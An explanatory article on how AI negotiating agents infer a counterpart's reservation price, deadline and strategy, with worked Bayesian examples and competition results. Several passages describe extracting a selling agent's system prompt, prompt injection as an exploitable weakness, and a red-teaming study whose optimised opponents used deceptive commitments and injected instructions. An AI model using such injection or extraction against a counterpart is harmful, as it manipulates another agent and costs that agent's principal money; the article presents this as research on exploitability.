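# How AI Agents Probe Opaque Counterparts in Markets and Negotiations

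## What does it mean to probe an opaque counterpart?

Software agents now buy, sell and bargain on behalf of people and firms, and increasingly they deal with other software agents. Many run on a large language model, a program trained on text that can read messages and write replies. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for instance, agents running on the company's Claude models struck 186 deals over the real belongings of 69 employees. Each agent in such a deal faces an opaque counterpart, meaning that it cannot inspect the other agent's code, instructions or private information. It can learn about that agent only from its offers, refusals and messages.

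The problem is older than language models. In 1951 George Brown proposed "fictitious play", in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as the other's strategy. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) traces the subject from there through chess, poker and automated negotiation. All these methods produce an opponent model, which is an agent's working estimate of its counterpart.

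### One sale and its vocabulary

Suppose a café owner wants to buy a used espresso machine from a dealer, and each uses an agent to negotiate. The buying agent can pay at most €900, and the selling agent can accept no less than €600. The owner and dealer are the principals, the people the agents act for. The €900 and €600 are reservation prices, the worst price each side will accept. These limits usually come from outside the negotiation. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, equate the reservation value with the best alternative to a deal, so an equally good machine at €850 across town would lower the buyer's limit to €850.

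Any price between €600 and €900 suits both sides better than no sale. Negotiation researchers call this range the zone of possible agreement. A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal compared with no deal. At a price $p$, the buyer gains $900 - p$ and the seller gains $p - 600$, so at €700 the buyer gains €200 and the seller €100. The two surpluses always add up to €300, and if the talks fail both sides get nothing. If the dealer's limit were €950, there would be no zone, and both agents would be right to walk away.

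The reservation price is one part of an agent's type, which is the set of private facts about the agent that matter to the deal. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a type from a reservation value, the payoff of the outside option, urgency, and a behavioural setting such as a conciliatory or aggressive stance. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next move from what it has seen. Two sellers with the same €600 reservation price can have quite different policies. For example, one might open at €1,000 and drop €50 a round, while the other opens at €800 and stays at that price.

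The mechanism is the set of rules that fixes which moves the agents may make and how those moves determine the outcome. In the price negotiation of Zhang and colleagues, the agents alternate offers, and each new offer may only move towards the other side, so a buyer that has bid €700 cannot go back to €650. Some mechanisms are incentive compatible, meaning that each party does best by reporting its type truthfully. Haggling is not, because a buyer that announces its €900 limit gives the seller a reason to hold out for €900.

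The buying agent hides its own limit and has to estimate the seller's. It starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the counterpart might be. Suppose it gives equal probability to two possible limits, €600 and €800. It opens at €620. That bid might win a bargain, but it is also a probe, a move chosen at least partly for what the reply will reveal. The selling agent counters with €850.

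Bayes' rule turns the reply into a new belief. In words: take the probability a hypothesis had before, multiply it by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and divide by the total probability of that evidence under all the hypotheses. In symbols, for hypotheses $H_1, \dots, H_n$ and evidence $E$:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

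If the buyer thinks a seller with an €800 limit would answer €850 nine times in ten, and a seller with a €600 limit would do so three times in ten, then an answer of €850 raises the probability of the €800 limit from 0.5 to $0.9 \times 0.5 / (0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.75$.

The true limit is €600, so the belief has moved the wrong way. The arithmetic is correct, but the figures of nine and three in ten are guesses about the seller's policy, and an estimate of the type is only as good as those guesses. If the selling agent answers every low bid with €850 whatever its limit, the reply is equally likely under both hypotheses and the belief should have stayed at one half. Baarslag and colleagues list the difficulty of setting these conditional probabilities among the drawbacks of Bayesian learning. Albrecht and Stone add a more fundamental drawback, which is that the rule ranks the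 hypotheses against each other but doesn't establish whether any of them is true. If the limit had been €700, which the buyer never considered, the probability would still have been divided between €600 and €800.

Now suppose the buyer learns that the seller lowers its price by €50 after every refusal. The buyer can refuse until the price reaches €600 and take the whole €300. A policy's exploitability is how much an opponent can gain from it in this way, measured against a stated baseline.

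### Four things worth finding out

A counterpart's type covers what it wants and what its limits are, while its policy determines what it will do next. *ChargingBoul* (2025), a paper on a negotiating agent, makes the same distinction between "preference modeling" and "strategy modeling". Baarslag and colleagues found that agents in the negotiation literature up to 2014 had tried to learn only four attributes of an opponent. The preference profile and the deadline belong to the type, and the bidding strategy and the rule for accepting offers belong to the policy. Knowing any of these can be worth money. For example, a buyer that knows the dealer must clear the shop by Friday can stall until Thursday, provided its own deadline is later.

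(The word "type" has a wider use in some of this literature. For Albrecht and Stone a type is a complete model of how an agent behaves, policy included. The narrower sense, private facts only, keeps the two questions apart.)

When the counterpart is a language model agent, a prober can also try to learn which model runs the agent and what instructions it carries. A principal typically gives its orders in a system prompt, a text that the model reads before the conversation starts. If the prompt contains the line "do not sell below €600", anyone who recovers the prompt learns the seller's minimum price without having to infer it by Bayes' rule. Extraction means reconstructing a hidden model, policy or set of instructions from its outputs. Knowing only which model runs the agent is still useful, because an opponent can rent the same model and practice against it.

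The last thing to probe for is a weakness, meaning a single regularity that an opponent can exploit, such as splitting the difference whenever asked or taking any offer in the final round. Another example is susceptibility to prompt injection, where a model follows instructions contained in text it was given as data. An opponent can find a weakness without understanding anything else about the agent. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) improved an opponent by automated search, with the opponent's profit as the only feedback. The search had no description of an attack, but it still produced probing, anchoring (opening with an extreme figure to pull the talks towards it) and deceptive commitments.

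### Reading code, querying freely, playing live

The difficulty of probing a counterpart depends on how much access an agent has to it. Source code gives the most access. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which each player submits a program and each program receives the other's code before play begins. In such a game, the café's agent could read the line that sets the minimum price, though understanding code still takes skill. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying a partner but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The models had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, at about 88% correct, and strategies that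 randomise were harder to judge. Code also allows a simpler approach, which *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyses. An agent can run the other agent to see what it will do, though this uses some resources.

Free querying requires a copy of the agent or unrestricted use of it, but not access to its code. The learner can put the agent in any situation, note its answer, wipe its memory and try again. If a selling agent always gives the same answer to the same bid, nine trials would be enough to find the lowest opening bid it accepts within a €300 range, to the euro, because each trial halves the remaining range.

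In a live negotiation, an agent can influence its target only by playing against it. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) places this kind of access between a fixed record of past behaviour and free querying. The café's agent may want to know how the seller behaves in the last round after the seller's other customers have left, but it cannot set up that situation. It can only bargain with legal moves until the last round and hope the other customers leave.

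Those moves can cost money, because the dealer can accept an offer the café made only to learn something. If the café bids €720 to see what happens, the dealer may accept, and the café pays €720 when €650 would have been enough. If it bids €620, the dealer may go to another customer, and the café loses the €200 it would have gained by buying at €700.

Exploratory actions can also change the counterpart's behaviour in unintended ways, Albrecht and Stone warn. They note that in most research on designing experiments, the downside of a query is known beforehand, whereas the long-term downside of an exploratory move against another agent is not. A seller that has received a bid of €620 may treat the buyer as a time-waster from then on.

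The buyer cannot rerun the negotiation. It ends if the dealer sells elsewhere, and even if it continues, the buyer will never see how the dealer would have answered an opening bid of €680. Baarslag and colleagues point out that people may exchange as few as ten bids in a negotiation, while software agents may exchange thousands in under a minute. This speed is of limited help, because even a thousand bids in one negotiation form a single history with one counterpart.

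### Watching, probing and manipulating

An agent probes when it chooses a move partly for the information the reply will give. A buyer that makes the offers it would have made anyway and updates its belief from the replies is observing passively, though it can still learn a good deal. The two are hard to separate in practice, since nearly every offer both seeks a deal and draws a reply. A workable test is whether the agent would have made the same move had it known that the reply would teach it nothing. The crudest way to probe is to make a random move now and then. Albrecht and Stone prefer methods that include the expected value of the information in the value of each move.

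Probing can cross from inference into manipulation. Making a low opening bid is ordinary bargaining, and so is concluding from slow concessions that a seller is near its limit. Telling the seller that the café can spend at most €650, when its limit is €900, plants a false belief. Hiding a command in a product enquiry so that the selling agent prints its instructions goes further, because it bypasses the agent's judgement altogether. Other cases are harder to classify. "What is the least you would take?" is an honest question, but a language model may answer it where a human dealer would laugh it off. Profit alone does not settle such cases. The search by Wang and colleagues kept any behaviour that was reliably profitable, whether it was hard bargaining, a feigned constraint or an injected instruction.

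Learning about a counterpart can benefit both sides. When agents negotiate only over price, one side's extra euro is the other's loss, but this can change when they also negotiate over a delivery date. Suppose delivery by Friday is worth €80 to the café and costs the dealer €20. A deal that includes it creates €60 more to share, but the agents will find it only if at least one of them works out what the other cares about. Baarslag and colleagues count such win-win agreements among the main reasons for building opponent models, along with avoiding failed or needlessly long talks. They also note that negotiators withhold private information for fear of exploitation, even though sharing it could leave both sides better off. Inferring that information from offers partly solves this problem, but an agent can use the same estimate of the dealer's delivery costs to find the better deal or to press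 the dealer for a lower price within it.

### Two measures of exploitability

The older measure comes from zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value, the expected payoff when both sides play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither gains by departing alone. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given counterpart policy. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the exploitability of player 1's strategy $\sigma_1$ as

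$$\epsilon_1(\sigma_1) = b_2(\sigma_1) - v_2^*$$

where $b_2(\sigma_1)$ is what player 2 earns with a best response and $v_2^*$ is what player 2 earns in equilibrium. Take rock-paper-scissors at one point a round, where the value is zero. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses on average a quarter of a point per round to an opponent that always plays paper. The exploitability is 0.25. But the opponent that always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, since scissors beats it every time. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of opponent modelling in poker-like games, makes the general point: a best response to a mistaken model can itself be highly exploitable.

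The espresso machine does not fit this definition. Both sides lose if the talks collapse, so the game is not zero-sum and has no single value to subtract. For bargaining agents Wang and colleagues therefore measure something else, the extra profit of an optimised opponent over the same opponent before optimisation:

$$\Delta = \bar{s}(\phi^\star, \pi) - \bar{s}(\phi_0, \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the fixed policy under test, $\phi_0$ the ordinary opponent, $\phi^\star$ the optimised one, and $\bar{s}$ the opponent's average surplus. In one game, two agents divide 100 units and each has a private cost of 30, which leaves 40 to share. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the ordinary opponent averaged 20.5, about half of the 40, and the optimised one averaged 65. Because the deal creates only 40, the target accepted splits that left it, on average, 25 units worse off than walking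 away. Against GPT-5.2, optimising the opponent raised its average from 20.25 to 39.10.

The two numbers measure different things. The game-theoretic one is defined by the strongest possible opponent and a baseline set by the game. That opponent is hard to compute in large games, so *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses a learned best response instead. The bargaining measure depends on the strongest opponent the search found and on the ordinary opponent the tester started from. A low score may therefore only mean that the search was poor, and a weak starting opponent inflates the score. The search also played repeatedly against a target that never changed, and a live counterpart does not allow that kind of practice.

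## What do a counterpart's offers and refusals reveal?

An agent in a live negotiation has only one history to learn from, consisting mostly of offers and refusals. Researchers have been developing methods for interpreting these moves since the late 1990s. Some estimate a counterpart's reservation price, others its deadline or priorities. All of them require an assumption about how the counterpart's moves depend on these private facts.

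### One refusal

Suppose the café's agent is also trying to buy a used coffee grinder. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to each of five possible reservation prices for the seller, €40, €50, €60, €70 and €80. It offers €55, and the selling agent refuses.

With a limit of €60 or more, the seller had to refuse, since a sale at €55 would leave it worse off. With a limit of €40 or €50 it would have made a profit, but it might still refuse in the hope of a better offer. Suppose a seller in that position accepts 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. The overall probability of a refusal is then

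$$P(\text{refusal}) = 0.2 \times (0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.76$$

Bayes' rule gives each of the two low limits a new probability of $0.2 \times 0.4 / 0.76 \approx 0.105$, and each of the three high limits $0.2 \times 1 / 0.76 \approx 0.263$. A cruder agent would take the refusal as proof that €55 was below the seller's limit. The two agents end up with different beliefs:

| Seller's limit | Before the offer | After, if sellers refuse 40% of profitable offers | After, if a refusal is proof |
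|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | 20% | 10.5% | 0% |
| €50 | 20% | 10.5% | 0% |
| €60 | 20% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| €70 | 20% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| €80 | 20% | 26.3% | 33.3% |

The average estimate rises from €60 to about €65 in the first case and to €70 in the second. The zeros are a bigger problem than the higher average, because Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities by new evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. If the seller's limit is really €50, the cruder agent will never again bid between €50 and €60, even though the seller would profit from such a bid.

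One published method, the "candidate elimination" algorithm described in a survey by Baarslag and colleagues, counts every offer from the counterpart as an example of what it accepts and every refusal as an example of what it does not. If a dealer offers a machine without a warranty and refuses the same deal with one, the algorithm rules out the warranty. This works when the counterpart accepts any deal it finds tolerable, but when the counterpart haggles, the algorithm rules out good deals that were refused only to get better terms.

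The 60% acceptance rate is a guess, or at best an average from past sales. If sellers accept 90% of profitable offers, a refusal of €55 leaves about a 3% chance that the limit is €50. If they accept only 10%, the chance is nearly 19%. Repeating the offer helps only if the seller decides afresh each time. In that case, at the 60% rate, a second refusal of €55 would lower the chances of the €40 and €50 limits to about 5% each. If the seller refuses everything in the first five rounds, a second refusal in those rounds would add no information.

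### Asking prices and mark-ups

A counteroffer is usually more informative than a bare refusal, because its size may depend on the seller's limit. *Bayesian learning in negotiation* (Zeng and Sycara, 1998) used this in one of the first opponent models for negotiating software. In the paper's example, the buyer thinks a supplier's limit is either $90 or $100, with equal odds, and knows that suppliers in the trade usually ask about 17% more than their limit. The supplier asks $117. The paper assigns that price a probability of 0.30 if the limit is $100 and 0.05 if it is $90, so the probability of the $100 limit rises from 50% to 85.7%. A buyer that bids its average estimate would raise its bid from $95 to $98.57.

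A supplier with a limit of $90 that adds 30% would also ask for $117, and the buyer would then be confident in the wrong answer.

Zeng and Sycara tested the method on 500 simulated bargains in each of three settings. Prices ran from 0 to 100, and every bargain had a zone of possible agreement. They scored each deal by multiplying the two sides' surpluses and dividing by the square of the zone's width, so an even split earns the maximum score of 0.25.

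| Who learns | Average joint score | Offers exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither side | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

The joint score was lowest when only the buyer learned, yet the buyer did better for itself then than when both sides learned. It had roughly estimated the seller's limit and took most of the surplus, and an uneven split lowers the joint score. When both sides made such estimates, deals became fairer.

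The comparison doesn't isolate learning, because the learners and non-learners also used different bidding rules, which may explain part of the difference. The non-learners cut or raised their price by a fixed 1.5% at each step, while the learners based their offers on their own limit and their estimate of the other side's. Zeng and Sycara also use a convergence theorem to argue that a Bayesian learner does at least as well as a non-learner in the long run, but they point out that a negotiation can end well before the estimate becomes accurate.

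### Fitting a concession curve

A sequence of offers has a shape, and many negotiating agents produce that shape from a formula. The best-known family comes from the computer scientist Peyman Faratin and colleagues, who described "time-dependent tactics", in which the next offer depends only on how much time has passed. For a seller that opens at a price $P_0$, has a limit $L$ and must finish by round $T$, the asking price in round $t$ is

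$$p(t) = L + (P_0 - L)\left(1 - \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/e}\right)$$

The price starts at $P_0$ and reaches the limit at the deadline. The number $e$ determines how it changes in between. At $e = 1$ the price falls in a straight line. When $e$ is below 1, the seller makes most of its price cuts late, a style that negotiation researchers call Boulware, and when $e$ is above 1, it makes most of them early.

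The buyer's agent fits the curve by non-linear regression. It guesses the unknown numbers, computes the prices they imply, adds up the squared differences from the prices it has seen, and adjusts the guess until the total stops shrinking. The search can settle on a poor answer that no small adjustment improves, so a careful agent repeats it from several starting guesses.

Even a perfect fit can leave the important numbers open. Suppose the espresso dealer opens at €1,000 and then asks €996, €984, €964 and €936. The total reductions are 4, 16, 36 and 64, or $4t^2$, which fits the formula exactly with $e = 0.5$. But a limit of €600 with a deadline in round 10 produces these prices, and so does a limit of €744 with a deadline in round 8, or €900 with a deadline in round 5. The reason is visible in the algebra. The reduction by round $t$ equals

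$$\frac{P_0 - L}{T^{1/e}}\; t^{1/e}$$

so before the deadline the prices reveal $e$ and the fraction in front, but never $L$ and $T$ separately. A café that can pay €900 can't tell from these four prices whether there is €300 to share or nothing.

If the café knows from outside the negotiation that the dealer must finish by round 8, the limit has to be €744. The methods in Baarslag and colleagues' survey use the same link between the deadline and the limit, or reservation price. One calculates the deadline from an estimate of the reservation price, and another estimates the reservation price when the deadline is public. The direction of an error matters, because a buyer that assumes too late a deadline or too low a limit for the seller may lose the deal altogether. The survey therefore recommends scoring both kinds of estimate with a measure that keeps the sign of the error.

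Some counterparts don't base their offers on time. A tit-for-tat agent, for example, answers a concession with a similar one. One method in the survey fits formulas based on time and on dwindling resources. If neither fits well, it classifies the counterpart as reacting to the other side's behaviour. It would therefore misclassify a time-based agent that uses an unfamiliar formula.

### Estimating priorities

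When a deal has several terms, the agent also wants to know which ones the counterpart cares about. Most methods start from an additive utility function, which scores a package by giving each term a weight and adding up:

$$u(\omega) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, e_i(\omega_i)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the value that the package sets for term $i$ (delivery on Friday, say), $e_i$ rates that value from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The function can't represent a term whose importance depends on another term, such as a warranty that matters only if delivery is late.

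Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov applied Bayes' rule to this function. As Baarslag and colleagues describe it, their method lists every possible ranking of the terms, combines each ranking with simple triangular shapes for the ratings $e_i$, and keeps a set of hypotheses about how fast the counterpart concedes. Suppose the dealer's second offer repeats the first but adds a six-month warranty. The new package might be worth 0.05 less to the dealer than the old one if warranties carry little weight for it, or 0.30 less if they carry a lot. An agent that expects concessions of about 0.05 a round shifts probability to the hypothesis that warranties carry little weight.

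The number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of terms, and seven terms have 5,040 possible rankings. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore added a faster version that learns weights and ratings separately. Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019) chose Bayesian learning for their agent in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* because it handles continuous terms such as an interest rate. They also considered its one assumption, a roughly constant rate of concession, weaker than those of other methods.

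Frequency models avoid the hypotheses altogether and count. They rest on the idea that a counterpart keeps asking for what it values and changes what it doesn't. Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, give the formulas of a popular version, which came from a competition agent called Smith. Let $C_v$ be the number of offers that contained value $v$ of a term, $C_i^{+}$ the count of that term's most frequent value, and $C_i^{\text{sum}}$ the total. Then

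$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{C_i^{+}}{C_i^{\text{sum}}}, \qquad \hat{e}_i(v) = \frac{C_v}{C_i^{+}}$$

and the model divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. Say the dealer has made ten offers. Nine had delivery next month and one had delivery on Friday. Five had no warranty, three had six months and two had a year. The raw weights are 0.9 for delivery and 0.5 for the warranty. Friday delivery without a warranty then scores $(0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 0.5 \times 1)/1.4 \approx 0.43$ for the dealer, and delivery next month with a full year's warranty scores $(0.9 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{5})/1.4 \approx 0.79$. If both suit the café equally well, its agent should propose the second.

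The counts also depend on how the counterpart bids. An agent that sends its opening package 50 times inflates the count for every term in it, even any it doesn't care about. A counterpart that knows about the counting can also repeat a term on purpose. *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunali, Aydogan and Sanchez-Anguix) nonetheless reports that frequency models outperform more complex ones such as Bayesian models, but warns that the frequency models' assumptions often fail in realistic settings.

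### Revealed preference

Economists infer preferences from choices more strictly. If a buyer picks one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the choice reveals a preference for the first. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat established the conditions under which a set of such choices could have come from maximising some utility function.

Suppose a café buys four kilos of coffee beans and one crate of milk on Monday, when beans cost €20 a kilo and milk costs €10 a crate. On Tuesday beans cost €10 and milk €20, and it buys one kilo and four crates. It spends €90 each day. On either day, the other day's purchase would have cost only €60, so the café preferred Monday's purchase on Monday and Tuesday's purchase on Tuesday. No single utility function that rises with both goods can produce both choices.

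Afriat's theorem rules out cycles of this kind at any length. A finite set of purchases fits some utility function, one in which more money to spend is always worth having, exactly when no chain of revealed preferences leads back to its start with at least one bundle in it strictly cheaper than the one chosen over it. An equivalent test looks for numbers $U_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$, one pair for each purchase, such that for every two purchases $s$ and $t$

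$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the bundle bought and $p_t$ the list of prices. $U_t$ is the utility of the bundle and $\lambda_t$ the value of an extra euro at that moment. A computer can solve these inequalities, and any solution yields a utility function that explains the purchases.

If there is one solution, there are many, because doubling every $U_t$ and $\lambda_t$ gives another. And if a utility function fits the purchases, so does any other function that ranks all bundles in the same order, because a choice shows which bundle a buyer prefers but not by how much. The data also don't fully determine how the buyer ranks bundles it hasn't faced. Suppose the café's agent offers the dealer pairs of packages and lets it pick one from each. The dealer takes €700 with Friday delivery over €660 without it, so Friday delivery costs the dealer at most €40.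 It takes €650 without Friday delivery over €660 with it, so the cost is at least €10. Any figure from €10 to €40 fits both picks, and another pair of packages could narrow the range.

This works because both packages were available. An ordinary offer is harder to interpret, since the counterpart chooses it partly because it likes the terms and partly because it expects the other side to accept them. A dealer may propose Friday delivery because it is cheap to provide, or because the dealer has noticed that the café is in a hurry.

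### One tough offer, several explanations

The same difficulty affects the most important inference in haggling, which is the lowest price the seller will accept. Suppose the espresso dealer asks €850 and repeats it for three rounds. Its limit may be €800. Its limit may also be €600, and it is either willing to wait for a better customer or bluffing because it has to clear the shop by Friday. If all three kinds of dealer are equally likely to hold at €850, then under Bayes' rule the buyer's beliefs about which one it faces should not change, however many rounds this goes on. Statisticians call this an identification problem, in which different causes produce the same data and more data of the same kind does not help.

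A move helps if the three dealers would respond to it differently. For example, the café could make a final offer of €750 and start to leave.

| Dealer | Likely reply to a final €750 | Likely price on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| High limit (€800) | Lets the café go | €800 or more |
| Patient (€600, no deadline) | Usually lets the café go | Little changed |
| Bluffing (€600, must sell by Friday) | Usually accepts | Well below €850 |

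If a dealer with a high limit would refuse with probability 1, a patient dealer with probability 0.7 and a bluffing dealer with probability 0.1, and all three are equally likely at the start, a refusal raises the high limit to about 56% and patience to 39%, and lowers the bluff to 6%. Refusal of the final offer therefore nearly rules out a bluff, but the other two dealers are still hard to tell apart. Waiting until Friday may not distinguish them. A much longer wait would, but the café may need its machine before then. A language model that reads the transcript without doing explicit arithmetic faces the same ambiguity.

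When a negotiation covers several terms, an agent needs to know the counterpart's preferences to recognise its strategy, but it can't infer those preferences without some idea of the strategy. If a dealer lowers its price by €50 and withdraws the warranty, for example, whether it has conceded anything depends on how much it values warranties. The counterpart's preferences can also change during the talks. Buron and colleagues built their agent for companies that sell unpaid invoices to a funder at a discount. If the customer pays an invoice during the negotiation, the seller may no longer need the money, and its earlier offers would then be an outdated guide to its urgency.

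Li and colleagues measured how many rounds a neural network needs to identify an opponent's strategy from its bids under favorable conditions. The opponent used one of ten known strategies, eight of them from competition finalists, and the network had trained on the same negotiation topic and on the set of preferences the opponent might have. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over four topics, the network was right 39% of the time after 20 rounds, 62% after 60, 67% after 80 and 92% after all 100. Li and colleagues suggest that the finalists stay tough until the end, so the last few bids distinguish them best. The negotiation is over by then, so the knowledge is useful only for the next one.

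Recognition was worst on the topic with the fewest possible deals, only 18. At least 82 of 100 offers on that topic had to be repeats, so an agent that conceded steadily looked much like one that barely conceded. When Li and colleagues trained the network on one topic and tested it on another, accuracy after 100 rounds ranged from 40% to 72%. They didn't test the network on any strategy outside the list of ten.

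### Results from the negotiation competition

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, held every year since 2010, is the main public test of these methods. In its standard league, pairs of agents with private preferences bargain over several terms, and the organisers rank them by average utility. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* that the top three agents of 2010 and 2011 did not model their opponents and still beat agents that did.

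They give two possible reasons. A bad model can be worse than none, because it keeps leading the agent to offer packages that the opponent dislikes. And when the deadline is in real time, updating a model takes time that the agent could use to try more offers.

The claim about the winners is too strong. According to the later survey, the agent that came third in 2011 forecast its opponents' concessions statistically, so it modelled their strategy, even if it did not model their preferences. One of the frequency models that the study tested also came from HardHeaded, the 2011 winner. The early rankings do show that agents that modelled their opponents did not always place well.

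You can't tell from a ranking how much a model contributes, because the agents also differ in how they bid and when they accept. Baarslag and colleagues therefore took the models out of the competition agents and ran them inside the same bidding strategies, comparing them with perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences and with no model. Li and colleagues, citing a further comparison by the same group, chose a frequency model because it was simple and performed well. In the wider literature, the survey found individual studies with gains in utility or in the share of talks that ended in a deal, but it could not rank the methods because most researchers had tested their own in their own setting against their own baseline.

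*ChargingBoul* describes a more recent entrant with a very light model. The agent estimates an opponent's preferences by counting, and its strategy from two indices computed after each negotiation. To compute the first index, the agent splits the opponent's bids into an earlier and a later half and counts the different bids in each. If the later half has more, it adds one to the index and splits that half again. An index of five or more means that new bids kept appearing until the end, and the agent labels the opponent Boulware. The second index does the same with the bids' average value to ChargingBoul, and separates opponents that concede from those that hardly do. In the next negotiation with the same opponent, the agent adjusts its own concession curve, conceding as late as a Boulware opponent did and accepting a lower minimum from one that concedes.

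In the 2022 competition, ChargingBoul came second with an average utility of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. The organisers reran the tournament after the developers of a rival agent had fixed a bug, and ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. It also came first when all the agents ran without their learning mechanisms. This suggests that much of its score came from a sound default bidding strategy, though it doesn't show that the learning was worthless, since its rivals also ran without theirs. When the developers of another agent later tested ChargingBoul against different opponents, it finished tenth with 0.62.

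ChargingBoul's classification of opponents also depends on the competition's format, in which the same agents could meet again. The agent plays its default strategy in the first negotiation and uses what it learned about the opponent's strategy from the second one on. It would never use this classification against a dealer it meets only once.

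## When is a probe worth what it costs?

A low bid can lose a sale, so a buyer using one to learn about a seller has to weigh that risk against the value of the reply. That value depends on what the buyer would do differently after hearing the reply and on how many more deals it expects to make with the same seller.

The coffee grinder's seller again has the same five equally likely limits, from €40 to €80, and the café values the grinder at €100. For simplicity, this seller accepts any offer at or above its limit and refuses all others, and the café gets one bid per grinder. A bid of €60 succeeds for three of the five limits and earns €40 when it does, an average of €24 per bid. A bid of €70 succeeds for four of the five and earns €30, which also averages €24. A bid of €40 averages €12, and bids of €50 and €80 average €20 each.

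If the agent knew the limit, it would bid exactly that and earn between €20 and €60, or €40 on average. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth €16 for one purchase, and the agent should never give up more than that to get it. The general definition compares the best decision after a reply with the best decision without one:

$$\text{VOI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

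Here $x$ is the probe, $y$ is the reply, $a$ is the next action, $u(a)$ is its payoff, and VOI is the value of information. If the agent would take the same action after every possible reply, the VOI is zero, even if the agent learns a lot from the replies.

### Buying once, twice and ten times

Suppose the owner is fitting out two cafés and will buy a second grinder from the same seller, whose limit stays the same. If the seller refuses a first bid of €60, its limit must be €70 or €80. The best second bid is then €80, which earns €20 for certain, while €70 would earn €30 half the time. If the seller accepts €60, the agent should bid €60 again, which earns €40 for certain, while a bid of €50 would earn €33 on average.

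The second purchase therefore earns $0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 20 = 32$ on average, €8 more than it would without the first reply. The whole gain comes from refusals, because an acceptance doesn't change the next bid. A first bid of €70 earns just as much on the first grinder, but its reply is worth only €4, so it earns €4 less over the two purchases.

| First bid | Average earned on first grinder | Value of the reply for a second grinder | Total over two grinders | Total over ten grinders |
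|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | €12 | €6 | €42 | €348 |
| €50 | €20 | €8 | €52 | €358 |
| €60 | €24 | €8 | €56 | €360 |
| €70 | €24 | €4 | €52 | €352 |
| €80 | €20 | €0 | €44 | €340 |

In the last column, every bid after the first is the best possible, found by working backwards from the tenth purchase. The best opening bid is still €60, though €50 is now only €2 worse. The later bids change more. With nine purchases left, an agent whose €60 bid succeeded should try €50, and then €40 if that works too. If the €60 bid was refused, it should try €70 before settling for €80.

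The seller has accepted €50, and the agent is deciding whether to bid €40 with eight purchases remaining. The seller's limit is equally likely to be €40 or €50. If it is €40, the lower bid saves €10 on each purchase, or €80 in all. If it is €50, the agent loses one sale worth €50 and then returns to its old price. The probe is worth making because the possible saving exceeds the equally likely loss, which is true whenever more than five purchases remain.

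A myopic agent, which considers only the current purchase when it bids, never takes that step. It opens at €60, keeps bidding €60 if the seller accepts, and pays €80 from then on if the seller refuses. Over ten grinders it averages €312 instead of €360. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the point to Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that a myopic seller can stay at a bad price permanently because it learns nothing about other prices while charging the one that looks best.

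### Learning a price by posting prices

The grinder example has only five possible limits. In 2003 Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton studied a seller that starts out knowing almost nothing. IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits their paper with founding the study of learning from posted prices. The seller has unlimited copies of something, such as a song, and offers each buyer one copy at a take-it-or-leave-it price. It learns only whether the buyer bought. Its regret is how much more revenue it would have earned by charging the best single price from the start.

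Regret grows with the number of buyers $T$ at a rate that depends on how the buyers' values are generated. The figures below give regret as a number of sales at the highest possible price, leaving out constants and slow-growing factors.

| Buyers' values | Regret grows like | 10,000 buyers | 1,000,000 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed value for everybody | $\log \log T$ | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Random draws from one unknown distribution | $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 | 1,000 |
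| Chosen by an adversary | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 | 10,000 |

When there is one fixed value to find, the obvious method is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. This works well when queries are free, but a live seller loses too much revenue this way. A price slightly below the buyer's value loses a few cents, while one slightly above it loses the whole sale, and binary search risks pricing too high about as often as too low.

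Suppose 10,000 buyers all value a song at 70 cents, and the seller knows only that the value is below €1. Binary search needs 14 prices to find the value to within a hundredth of a cent, and buyers refuse seven of them. The seller's total regret, meaning the revenue lost compared with charging every buyer 70 cents, is about €5.70.

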